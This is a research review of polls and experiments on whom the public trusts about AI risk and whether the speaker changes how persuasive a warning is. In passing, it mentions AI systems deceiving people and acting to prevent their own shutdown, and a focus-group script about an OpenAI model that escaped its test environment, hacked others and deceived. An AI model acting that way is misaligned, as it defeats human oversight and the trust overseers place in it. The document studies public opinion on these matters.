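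Many people both distrust the leaders of AI companies and fear AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of US adults released on 30 September, found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in these leaders and 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Because the two figures add up to 147 per cent, at least 47 per cent of respondents must have held both views. Some of the leaders have voiced the same concern, so these respondents share it with people they distrust.

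The claim that AI is overhyped also has limited public support. In a survey by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, 21 per cent of US adults said people make AI a bigger deal than it really is, 36 per cent said people make it a smaller deal, and another 36 per cent said people describe it about right. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed the results in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. The question covered AI in general, though, so those who think the public underrates AI may be thinking of its benefits.

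### Whom people trust on AI

Pollsters have asked about trust in several ways. YouGov, in a survey for Anthropic (2026), asked nearly 52,000 people whom they trust to decide how AI is developed and used. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in the Pew report *Americans and AI 2026*, asked about confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly and in the government to regulate it. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), respondents had to choose between a chief executive and their own member of Congress. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a poll for the broadcaster CNBC in which young adults judged nine named executives.

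Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked people whose guidance they trust on AI safety, which is the survey question closest to trust in a warning. The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning nonprofit behind the survey, summarised the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

| Survey | Date and sample | What people judged | Result |
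|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 US adults | Most trusted for guidance on AI safety | 69% named AI researchers (at universities or nonprofits) or international bodies; about 20% trusted no one |
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
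| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026, 5,119 US adults | Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the government to regulate it effectively | Little or none in companies 59%, in the government 67% |
| Washington AI Network | Published June 2026, over 1,500 US adults | Whose judgement they trust more on AI regulation | Their member of Congress 34%, an AI company's chief executive 26%, not sure 40% |
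| Wilkins | Aug 2026, over 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 34 | "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | Alex Karp (Palantir) distrusted by 81%, Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) by 71%, Sam Altman (OpenAI) by 69%; Satya Nadella (Microsoft) trusted by 35%, the best result |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026, US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |

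Distrust of companies is the most consistent result, and it appeared even in a poll that an AI company paid for. It may also be growing. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found Americans less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and Semafor gives the latest figure as 27 per cent. In *Key finding*, published by Pew on 4 December, Ludwig (2026) reports that few Americans are confident that technology company leaders will act in the public's best interests.

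Most of these questions are about conduct or power, and a person can think an executive will act irresponsibly but still believe him when he says his product is dangerous. The CNBC poll also doesn't suggest that warning the public improves an executive's reputation much. Altman signed the 2023 statement and Zuckerberg did not, but their distrust scores are two points apart, which could easily be chance in a sample of about 1,000.

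Wording probably explains some of the apparent contradictions. International bodies are among the most trusted sources in the Bryson Gillette survey, but only 20 per cent of people trust them in Anthropic's. The question was about guidance in the first survey and decisions in the second, and people may welcome advice from a body that they don't want in charge. The Bryson Gillette participants also read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and rated lists of benefits and risks, which may have influenced their answers. In Anthropic's survey, "independent experts" did best, but that label already implies that the experts have no stake. Listeners have to judge for themselves whether a real speaker, such as a professor with industry funding, is independent.

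The Bryson Gillette survey also counts against the idea that people fear AI mainly because they trust those who warn about it. Among people very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30 per cent trusted no one for guidance on safety, compared with about 20 per cent of all adults. Many of the most worried people must have become worried without the influence of an adviser they trusted, or have since lost that trust.

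### Online creators

Polls ask about creators less often than about executives. In the Bryson Gillette survey, respondents' leading sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. The pollsters also scored people on 16 questions about what AI can already do. High scorers relied mostly on science communicators and traditional news, while everyone else relied mostly on social media and traditional news.

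High scorers were also more alarmed, with 79 per cent considering potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. But a high score partly measures whether someone has heard and accepted the message of AI safety researchers. The pollsters counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, which are findings those researchers publicise. High scorers were also older and more often had a college education. These results are therefore weak evidence that science communicators alarm people by teaching them the facts.

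These answers show where people get information, not whom they trust. The pollsters' summary of the most trusted sources for safety guidance includes university researchers and independent technology journalists, but not social media or science communicators. That comparison is rough because "social media" could mean a Veritasium video, an Anthropic employee's resignation post or an anonymous joke. People may also distrust online personalities in general but trust a presenter they have watched for years. To measure trust in creators who talk about AI, pollsters would need to name particular channels and compare regular viewers' answers with those of people who have only heard of the channels.

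### Whether trust has become more partisan

Trust in institutions on AI has shifted along party lines since 2024, while worry about AI has stayed much the same across parties. Gottfried and colleagues compare Pew's results from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with those from February 2026, under Donald Trump. The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in ... | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
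|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans and Democrats swapped places on trust in the government, and the gap between them is slightly smaller than before. The swap seems to have come soon after the change of president. The Next Web cites a separate Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, in which 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. People asked about "the government" apparently think of whoever runs it. CBS News also found that Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

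Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answer about AI companies in 2024 but differed by 12 points in 2026. This may be because several technology leaders have allied themselves with Trump, though that can't be confirmed from Pew's figures.

Liberals and conservatives differed little in their views of AI scientists in early 2025. Walter and colleagues averaged all 13 survey items and found liberals 0.28 points more favourable than conservatives towards AI scientists, down from 0.48 the year before. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and, in 2023, 1.32 for climate scientists. Political ideology accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in people's views of AI science in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for science in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Dror Walter said that AI had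 not become politicised in the US, "at least not yet". His latest figures come from the month after Trump's inauguration, a year before Pew found the split over companies.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a newer survey, of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, that asked about policy instead of scientists. Majorities of Democrats (77 per cent) and Republicans (53 per cent) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point party gap was the smallest among the issues tested. Mentioning a politician can make almost any question partisan, so there is reason to expect that a politician who warns about AI will divide audiences more than a scientist would.

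Belief in the danger of AI barely differs by party. For *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Asked how risky AI will be for society, 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale. The parties did differ in whether they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an October 2026 report on an AP-NORC poll, Ortutay and Sanders also describe worries about AI as crossing party lines. If belief in the danger depended heavily on trust in scientists or companies, the parties should differ more in how worried they are.

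### Why some people reject the 2023 statement

Another way to find out whether distrust of the speakers matters is to ask people why they reject a warning. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement to 1,101 US adults from an online participant pool and asked whether they agreed and why. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with some comments fitting more than one.

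| Theme | Share of the people who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

None of these themes concerns the people behind the statement. Rethink Priorities listed even an objection that only two people made, so it would presumably have mentioned if many had called the signatories self-interested or ignorant. The most common objection may partly reflect the wording of the statement, which compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people replied that those dangers, or climate change, were more urgent, though some of them might still support action on AI. Younger participants raised other priorities more often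 than older ones (43 against 28 per cent), but Rethink Priorities had not planned that comparison and calls for larger studies to confirm it.

The absence of distrust from the list is limited evidence because the question was about a sentence, and people asked to respond to a sentence will mostly discuss what it says. Someone who hears the same warning from an executive on television can also react to the speaker and the company. One researcher sorted the comments and a second reviewed the results, so they did not classify the comments independently. The sample was also not weighted to match the population.

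### Why stated reasons and correlations don't show causes

People often can't tell why they hold a view, and Rethink Priorities cautions that the reasons they give may be explanations they construct afterwards. Someone who dislikes technology billionaires might reject the 2023 statement for that reason but write that climate change matters more, because that sounds like a better argument. Conversely, someone who finds extinction absurd might say that the companies only want publicity. Even an accurate reason may not be decisive, because a person with three objections who names one would probably still disagree after a campaigner had answered it.

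Ratings of trust have a similar problem, because they depend partly on how good the speaker's arguments seem, as in the Missouri experiment on the graduation exam. If a poll found that people who trust AI researchers are more worried about AI, the reason might be that worried people come to trust researchers who agree with them. Something else, such as regularly reading about technology, might also have produced both the trust and the worry.

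A lack of correlation can also mislead, because two opposing effects can cancel out. Eom and colleagues divided people into three groups by how much authority they grant science, a measure that combines trust in its methods, deference to scientists in public decisions and a belief that science benefits society. In the low group, 53 per cent put AI's risk to society in the top two points of the scale, compared with 44 per cent of the middle group and 48 per cent of the high group. The groups differed more on AI's benefits, which 18 per cent of the low group expected to be large, compared with 37 per cent of the high group. Trust in science could make people take scientists' warnings more seriously and also make them more hopeful about new technology, which could leave their overall fear of AI roughly unchanged. Researchers would need a messenger experiment to separate the two effects.

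## Experiments that change who delivers a message about AI

Few experiments have kept a message about AI the same and changed only who delivers it. The largest of these tested claims about electricity use, not catastrophe. Other experiments on AI changed the wording along with the speaker, or used the same speaker throughout.

### Scientists and news articles on AI's energy use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether Americans respond differently to the same facts when they come from a scientist rather than the news. They recruited adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and kept 2,142 after removing those who rushed or could not say what the survey was about.

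Participants were randomly assigned to five groups of about 430. A control group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by 40 per cent if combined with other measures. The other two read that building AI into every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. Within each pair, the texts were nearly identical, but one cited a scientific study or a scientist's analysis and linked to a journal article, while the other cited "a recent news article" and linked to a news report.

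Participants then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100. On AI's effect on the environment, the control group averaged 8.5, a slightly favourable view. The table shows how far each text moved the average from the control group's, adjusted for participants' backgrounds and habits.

| Outcome | Positive text, scientist | Positive text, news | Negative text, scientist | Negative text, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
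| AI will be good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Government should fund AI-run heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| Prefers a traditional fridge to an AI-enabled one | −16.8 | −7.7 | +4.2 | +4.1 |

The content of the text mattered far more than its source. The negative text mentioned only energy and emissions, but it made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. This effect was the same for either source.

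The messenger made a statistically significant difference only to people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. After the positive text, those who had read the scientist's version leaned 9 points further towards that fridge than those who had read the news version (p = 0.036). But Brodeur and colleagues measured 14 outcomes after each of two kinds of text, which allows 28 comparisons between scientist and news. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences, so the fridge result is probably noise.

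Brodeur and colleagues chose groups large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of them, or roughly 11 points on the environment question. The average advantage of credible sources in Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis would be about 20 points on that question. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, but it could easily have missed one of 5 points.

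### Why the source may have made no difference

The participants did trust scientists more than the news media. Before any reading, the control group rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from the news media at 47. But both versions of the text reported scientific findings. A figure such as 29.2 terawatt-hours sounds like a researcher's calculation whoever reports it, so readers of the news version may have attributed it to scientists.

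The texts also gave no sign that the scientist or the journalist would gain from praising or criticising AI. The experiment therefore tested a modest difference in expertise but not perceived objectivity, which is what people usually argue about when a company leader or a campaigner warns of extinction.

The subject may also have made the source less important. Electricity use is measurable, and comparing it with Ireland's gives readers a reason to be concerned whether or not they trust the source. The source may matter more for claims about AI catastrophe, which most people can't check, though not to readers who find the idea too absurd to accept from anyone.

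Some participants may not have noticed the source, because only a few words and a link identified it. Brodeur and colleagues asked them afterwards which source the text had mentioned, but do not report how many answered correctly. They had also planned to check whether the results depended on how much people trusted scientists and the news media, but left that for later work. This matters because people who trust scientists may have responded more to the scientist's version and people who distrust them less, which could leave the average unchanged.

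### Labels that readers noticed and believed

In another experiment, nearly all participants believed what they were told about a message's author, but this made no detectable difference to how much the message persuaded them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written their message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

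The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.04 points less among people who thought an AI had written their message than among those who thought a human expert had, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Any advantage for the human expert was therefore probably no more than about 3 points, less than a third of the messages' average effect. Labelling the author as a human expert also had no significant advantage over giving no author.

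When asked, 94.6 per cent of the people given the AI label and 89.3 per cent of those given the human label said they believed it. Among those who believed the label, the human expert's advantage grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). This comparison is less reliable than the main one because it excludes more than twice as many people from the human-label group as from the AI-label group, so the two groups may no longer be alike. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

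The experiment tested a narrow difference between authors, because both labels described the author as an expert and neither suggested a motive. The messages relied on evidence and logic, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people find such writing credible whoever the author is. They chose policies on which few people hold firm views, to leave room for persuasion. Their result suggests that a well-argued text on an unfamiliar subject can persuade without a named expert. It is little evidence of how people treat a speaker they suspect of having something to gain.

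### Expert and non-expert critics on social media

Online creators' profiles tell the audience much more about them than a one-line label would. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, imitated such profiles in a laboratory experiment with 102 students in China. Each participant read 24 mock posts from the social media platform Weibo, all critical of AI. Half came from "experts", a group that included academic scientists, executives of AI companies and people who regularly recommend AI tools. The other half came from popular accounts without such expertise. In each group, half the posts were emotional and half were calm. Raters in a separate test had scored the experts' profiles between 3.28 and 3.83 out of 5 for expertise, and the others between 1.61 and 2.39.

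After each post, participants rated AI's usefulness and ease of use on seven-point scales. They rated AI as slightly more useful after experts had criticised it (4.77) than after non-experts had (4.58). The gap was smaller for ease of use (3.91 against 3.83). Liu and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that people distrust experts and so react against what they say.

Simpler explanations are possible. Each profile had its own two posts, so some of the gap between experts and non-experts may come from differences in the texts. A profile of someone who recommends AI tools may also remind readers that AI is useful, even when the post below it criticizes AI. And because Liu and colleagues had no group that read nothing, they can't tell whether expert criticism raised people's opinion of AI or only lowered it less than non-expert criticism did.

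The students' anxiety about AI is more relevant to warnings than how useful they thought it was. The anxiety questions included whether AI might harm humans in pursuit of a goal. Calm critical posts left readers less anxious when they came from experts than when they came from non-experts, and emotional ones left them about equally anxious from either. This is only weak evidence that credentials fail to add force to a warning, because the study used one small student sample and the texts differed between speakers.

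### Telling people that scientists agree

A message can also gain credibility from a whole profession. According to the gateway belief model, developed mainly for climate change, people who learn that scientists agree on something raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. This affects their own beliefs and feelings, and then their support for action.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech University and Stony Brook University, reports two experiments that applied the model to AI. Messages about scientific consensus made people perceive more agreement among scientists, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. In this way, the messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The beliefs mattered more when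 scientists seemed poor at working together, and hope mattered more when they seemed good at it.

Researchers calculate the indirect effect through hope by multiplying three estimates: how much the message raises perceived agreement, how much more hope goes with each extra unit of perceived agreement, and how much more support goes with each extra unit of hope. If they choose at random who sees the message, the first estimate is causal, but the other two are still correlations. For example, hopeful people may assume that scientists share their hope. So a clear indirect effect is weaker evidence of persuasion than a direct difference in support between people who saw the message and people who didn't.

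These messages promoted beneficial uses of AI. A campaigner could not simply reverse them to warn of extinction, because experts disagree about that risk. An honest consensus message would have to make a narrower claim, such as that most of Field's respondents thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and also mention that many of them thought such risks were overstated.

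The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement avoids this problem because it is an endorsement. A list of several hundred eminent signatories shows that many experts are worried, but not what share of the field they make up. Researchers could test how much the names add to the statement's persuasiveness by giving one group the statement alone, a second group the statement with its best-known signatories, and a third group both plus the fact that Yann LeCun did not sign.

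A consensus message may also change what people think of the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes this for climate change and examines it in an experiment with 2,545 Americans. AI researchers who agree that their own field is dangerous might seem unusually honest, or they might seem reckless for continuing to work in it.

### Warnings attributed to company leaders

The closest thing to a test of company leaders as messengers on AI catastrophe comes from focus groups that Engagious, a message-testing firm, held in two rounds in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies,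 had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

Distrust of AI companies does not easily explain that difference. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Democrats had less confidence in the companies than Republicans did, so liberals should have been harder to persuade. Liberals may have found the warnings more credible because they went against the speakers' own interests, or they may already have been more open to the case for regulation. Because the script named all three men together, the sessions can't show whether one of them put conservatives off.

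For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". A real incident may well persuade people better than an executive's word, but this comparison can't establish that, because the firm also rewrote other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random.

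The research behind *Paper Summary*, on how the American and Dutch public respond to warnings of extinction by AI, also varied speaker and content together. The materials included a video of Musk, a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning, and articles from Salon and Vox. If a video made people more worried than an article did, the cause could be the speaker, the argument or the medium.

Other researchers have deliberately kept the speaker out of their experiments. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and gave some of them an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced text about AI and jobs. Each text was presented as a fictitious political statement so that nobody would mistake it for a real leader's speech. That was sensible for a study of content, but it means the experiment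 did not measure how the speaker's identity affects people's response.

No published experiment appears to have given randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI catastrophe and told each group it came from a different source, such as a company leader, an academic, a former employee or a creator. Claims that one of these speakers is the most believable on this subject therefore rest on surveys, experiments about other topics, or guesswork.

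### What a proper test would need

If participants overlook the source label or don't believe it, a null result shows only that the label failed. Researchers can ask participants afterwards who was speaking, as Gallegos and colleagues did. A photograph, a short biography or a video introduction would be harder to miss than a phrase in the middle of a paragraph, and closer to how people meet speakers in everyday life.

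The audience must also see the speakers as differing in the quality being tested, as Hovland and Weiss's students did with Oppenheimer and Pravda. For AI, researchers would need participants to rate each speaker's knowledge and motives separately. A company leader and a professor differ in both, so a difference in how much participants believed them would not show which quality mattered. A cleaner design would use the same professor throughout and tell only some participants that she owns shares in an AI company, or that she gave them up before speaking.

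The message must be one that every speaker could plausibly give. A former employee's account of resigning makes no sense from a chief executive, so the shared text would have to omit it, even though it is part of what makes the former employee persuasive. The speaker's biography could mention the resignation instead. The experiment should also use several people for each type of speaker. If Sam Altman were the only executive, the results might reflect what people think of him rather than of executives in general.

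The sample would have to be large but feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each. That is 400 per group for a difference of 0.2, close to what Brodeur and colleagues planned, and 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. With four types of speaker, detecting the smaller difference would take 6,400 people in total, or nearly 10,000 with a stricter significance threshold to account for the six possible pairings, which is still fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited.

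Even this experiment would not measure whom people choose to listen to, because participants have to read whatever the researchers give them. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes studies by a researcher named Tormala in which people were more open to hearing an opposing political view when it came from an AI. They thought an AI did not intend to persuade them, was not inherently biased and had access to a lot of information. If people also avoid human speakers who seem biased, a campaigner who seems biased could lose most of the audience before making any argument. To measure that, researchers would have to let participants choose among several speakers' videos, then record which ones they opened and how long they watched.

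## Experiments on advocacy, funding and disclosure in other sciences

Climate and health researchers have run a kind of experiment that is missing from research on AI. They keep a scientist or a clinical trial the same and change only whether the scientist campaigns or who paid for the trial. Most of these experiments measure how credible participants find the scientist or the finding, and few measure whether beliefs about the subject change. Campaigning reduces a scientist's credibility less in these experiments than many scientists fear. The results on funding are more mixed.

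### Scientists who recommend policies

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and showed American adults his biography and a Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. Versions of the post had six levels of advocacy, from reporting recent evidence to recommending a specific policy. A member of the team reports in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson seemed as credible when he called for action, or for lower emissions from coal plants, as when he described the evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and the loss was slight, according to Eos's *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

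The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* reports a sample of 1,235 people, or about 200 for each level of advocacy. With groups of that size, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of about 0.28 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. The advocacy was also mild. Participants saw a post about an interview but not the interview, and they rated all of Wilson's statements as more scientific than political. Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the findings, but *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* quotes his warning that they do not give scientists a "green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions.

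In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) extended the experiment to four topics and 2,453 US adults. Participants read an extract from a newspaper article in which Wilson described a danger. In some versions, he also proposed either a mild measure or a more controversial one. The table shows how each proposal changed his credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the danger alone. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

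| Danger | Mild proposal | Change in credibility | Controversial proposal | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory annual flu shots | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medicinal use | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28* | Limits on coastal development | +0.26* |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.29* | Binding regulation | +0.01 |

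The largest loss of credibility, about a quarter of a standard deviation, came from proposing compulsory flu shots. Beall and colleagues suggest that the proposal provoked people because it would apply to everyone, whereas few Americans own coastal land. Recommending a policy did not in itself make Wilson less credible, and on two topics readers preferred a scientist who offered a solution.

By analogy, an AI researcher who calls for outside testing of new models probably risks little credibility. One who wants to ban a tool that listeners use every day is closer to Wilson when he proposed compulsory vaccination. But Wilson told readers that research by many other experts supported his proposal, and nobody contradicted him. A researcher who warns of extinction lacks that advantage, because an equally qualified opponent may well reply in the same programme.

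Beall and colleagues also asked participants why they thought Wilson had written the article. On all four topics, those who thought he wanted to promote himself found him less credible, by about 0.1 points for each extra point of suspicion on a seven-point scale. Those who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible, by 0.26 to 0.41 points. Suspecting a political motive was not detectably related to credibility. Believing that he wanted to persuade people was associated with slightly higher credibility on two topics and with lower credibility on none. These are correlations, and people who already liked Wilson may have credited him with good motives. If perceived motives do affect credibility, people who campaign on AI risk losing more of it by seeming to promote themselves than by being open about wanting to persuade.

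### Topics that suggest a political side

A scientist can seem political without recommending anything. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, analysed responses from 808 people who had read only Wilson's description of a danger. The data appear to come from the same 2015 survey that Beall and colleagues used, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

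Participants rated Wilson's politics on a five-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They rated him 0.46 points more conservative when he wrote about the dangers of marijuana than when he wrote about flu, and 0.25 points more liberal when he wrote about climate change. Most ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, so a single article did not make most participants see him as a partisan.

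Controversial topics also made Wilson less credible. His score was 0.56 points lower for marijuana and 0.33 points lower for climate change than for flu, although climate change and severe weather did not differ significantly. His perceived politics did not explain the lower scores across the whole sample, partly because liberals and conservatives reacted in opposite ways. Writing about marijuana made him look conservative, which was associated with 0.22 points more credibility among conservatives and 0.40 points less among liberals. Some readers may also have found him less credible because they doubted that marijuana is as dangerous as he said.

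Since Democrats and Republicans worry about AI to much the same degree, a warning about it currently reveals little about the speaker's party unless the speaker is open about it. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, had 1,005 US adults choose between pairs of invented scientists for a post advising local government. On average, participants preferred scientists with no party, but Republicans favoured fellow Republicans, while Democrats liked Democratic and independent scientists about equally. The scientists delivered no message, so the experiment measured whom people would appoint rather than whom they would believe. Advising a government is also a more political job than explaining research.

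### Trust in the speaker and belief in the cause

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told Eos that whether a credible scientist changes people's attitudes is a separate question from whether advocacy harms credibility. Researchers have since studied both questions in the same experiments.

van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults an article by an invented professor on replacing garden tiles with plants. In the neutral version he only presented facts. In the advocacy version he also urged readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. The advocate seemed slightly more credible, although average scores for every version lay between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. His largest gain was in how sensitive he seemed. But his readers felt no more inclined to change their gardens than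 readers of the neutral version did. People who cared less about climate change rated the advocate a little lower than the neutral professor, so a campaigner may appeal most to people who already agree. Gardening is also an easy subject on which to campaign, since few readers feel threatened by it.

The average credibility score may hide a loss of perceived objectivity. As van Sebille and colleagues report, a 2021 study of Americans and Germans by Viktoria Cologna and others found that advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. Advocacy also made people more likely to think the scientist acted in society's interest. The nine-item scale that van Sebille, Beall and Vraga used covers competence, integrity and goodwill but has no item for objectivity, so a speaker could look more biased and still score higher overall.

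Joining a protest is a stronger form of advocacy. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 US adults a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a lawful march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, in others an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others he joined it.

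The scientist's involvement did not change participants' support for drilling or their trust in environmental scientists in general. For both outcomes, the data were almost 40 times more probable if his involvement had no effect than if it had one (a Bayes factor of almost 40). His involvement also made no apparent difference to how much of a possible $100 prize participants offered to environmental groups.

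The evidence about trust in the scientist is weaker. Participants trusted him about as much when he joined the protest as when he only endorsed it, but the data favoured "no difference" by less than two to one. More importantly, no group read about him staying neutral, so the experiment can't show how taking a side at all affected trust in him.

Participants supported the activists much less after civil disobedience than after a lawful march, but their views on drilling were about the same. So people can disapprove of campaigners without turning against their cause. However, opinions on drilling are long-standing and closely tied to party, and the messenger might matter more on a newer subject. Dablander and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on falling wind speeds, an effect of climate change that few people have heard of. Undergraduates thought the risk to humanity was greater if they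 read about a scientist engaging in civil disobedience than if they read about one who only urged people to act, but they rated the two scientists equally credible. Extinction by AI is also an unfamiliar risk, but a student sample is weak evidence about the public.

A campaigner who loses a measurable amount of credibility may remain nearly as persuasive, at least with people who keep listening. Suppose the credible and less credible speakers in Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis differed by two standard deviations in perceived credibility, and that this gap shifted attitudes by 0.4 standard deviations. If the relationship is roughly linear, Wilson's loss of credibility over compulsory flu shots would reduce his influence on attitudes by about 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need more than 5,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. The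 two-standard-deviation gap is a guess, but a much smaller gap would still imply a modest effect.

### Doctors who learn who paid for a trial

The best-known experiment on funding concerns medicine, where the sponsor often stands to profit from a favourable result. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American specialists in internal medicine to judge summaries of invented drug trials. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three summaries, which differed in the trial's rigour and in whether the funder was a large drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or unnamed. The doctors recognised the differences in rigour, but when trials were equally rigorous, they found company-funded results less credible than those funded by the NIH or an unnamed source, and were less willing to act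 on them.

The doctors therefore objected to company funding, not to all funding. The groups that sponsor warnings about AI are often nonprofits that promote a cause and sell no product. Some listeners will see these groups as public-interest funders like the NIH, and others will think their commitment to the cause biases them as much as profit would.

It is reasonable to discount company-funded results somewhat. The Incidental Economist points out that even a careful reader can't tell from a summary whether a company withheld data or left unfavourable trials unpublished. It is unclear how large the discount should be, because examples of misconduct in industry don't show how much more common it is there than elsewhere.

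The doctors may have reacted partly as they thought the researchers expected (a demand effect). NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying how doctors respond to disclosed funding. Each doctor also read several summaries, so the change of funder would have been easy to notice.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) concealed their study's purpose from participants and did not find the same drop in confidence. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, they gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, adapted from a real company-funded trial with a favourable conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence in the conclusion was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the company than when it didn't. When the summary also listed the trial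 authors' ties to the company, confidence was 0.4 points lower than with no disclosure. Both differences could easily be chance. The researchers planned the study to detect a large effect, and their data are still compatible with full disclosure lowering confidence by as much as 1.3 points.

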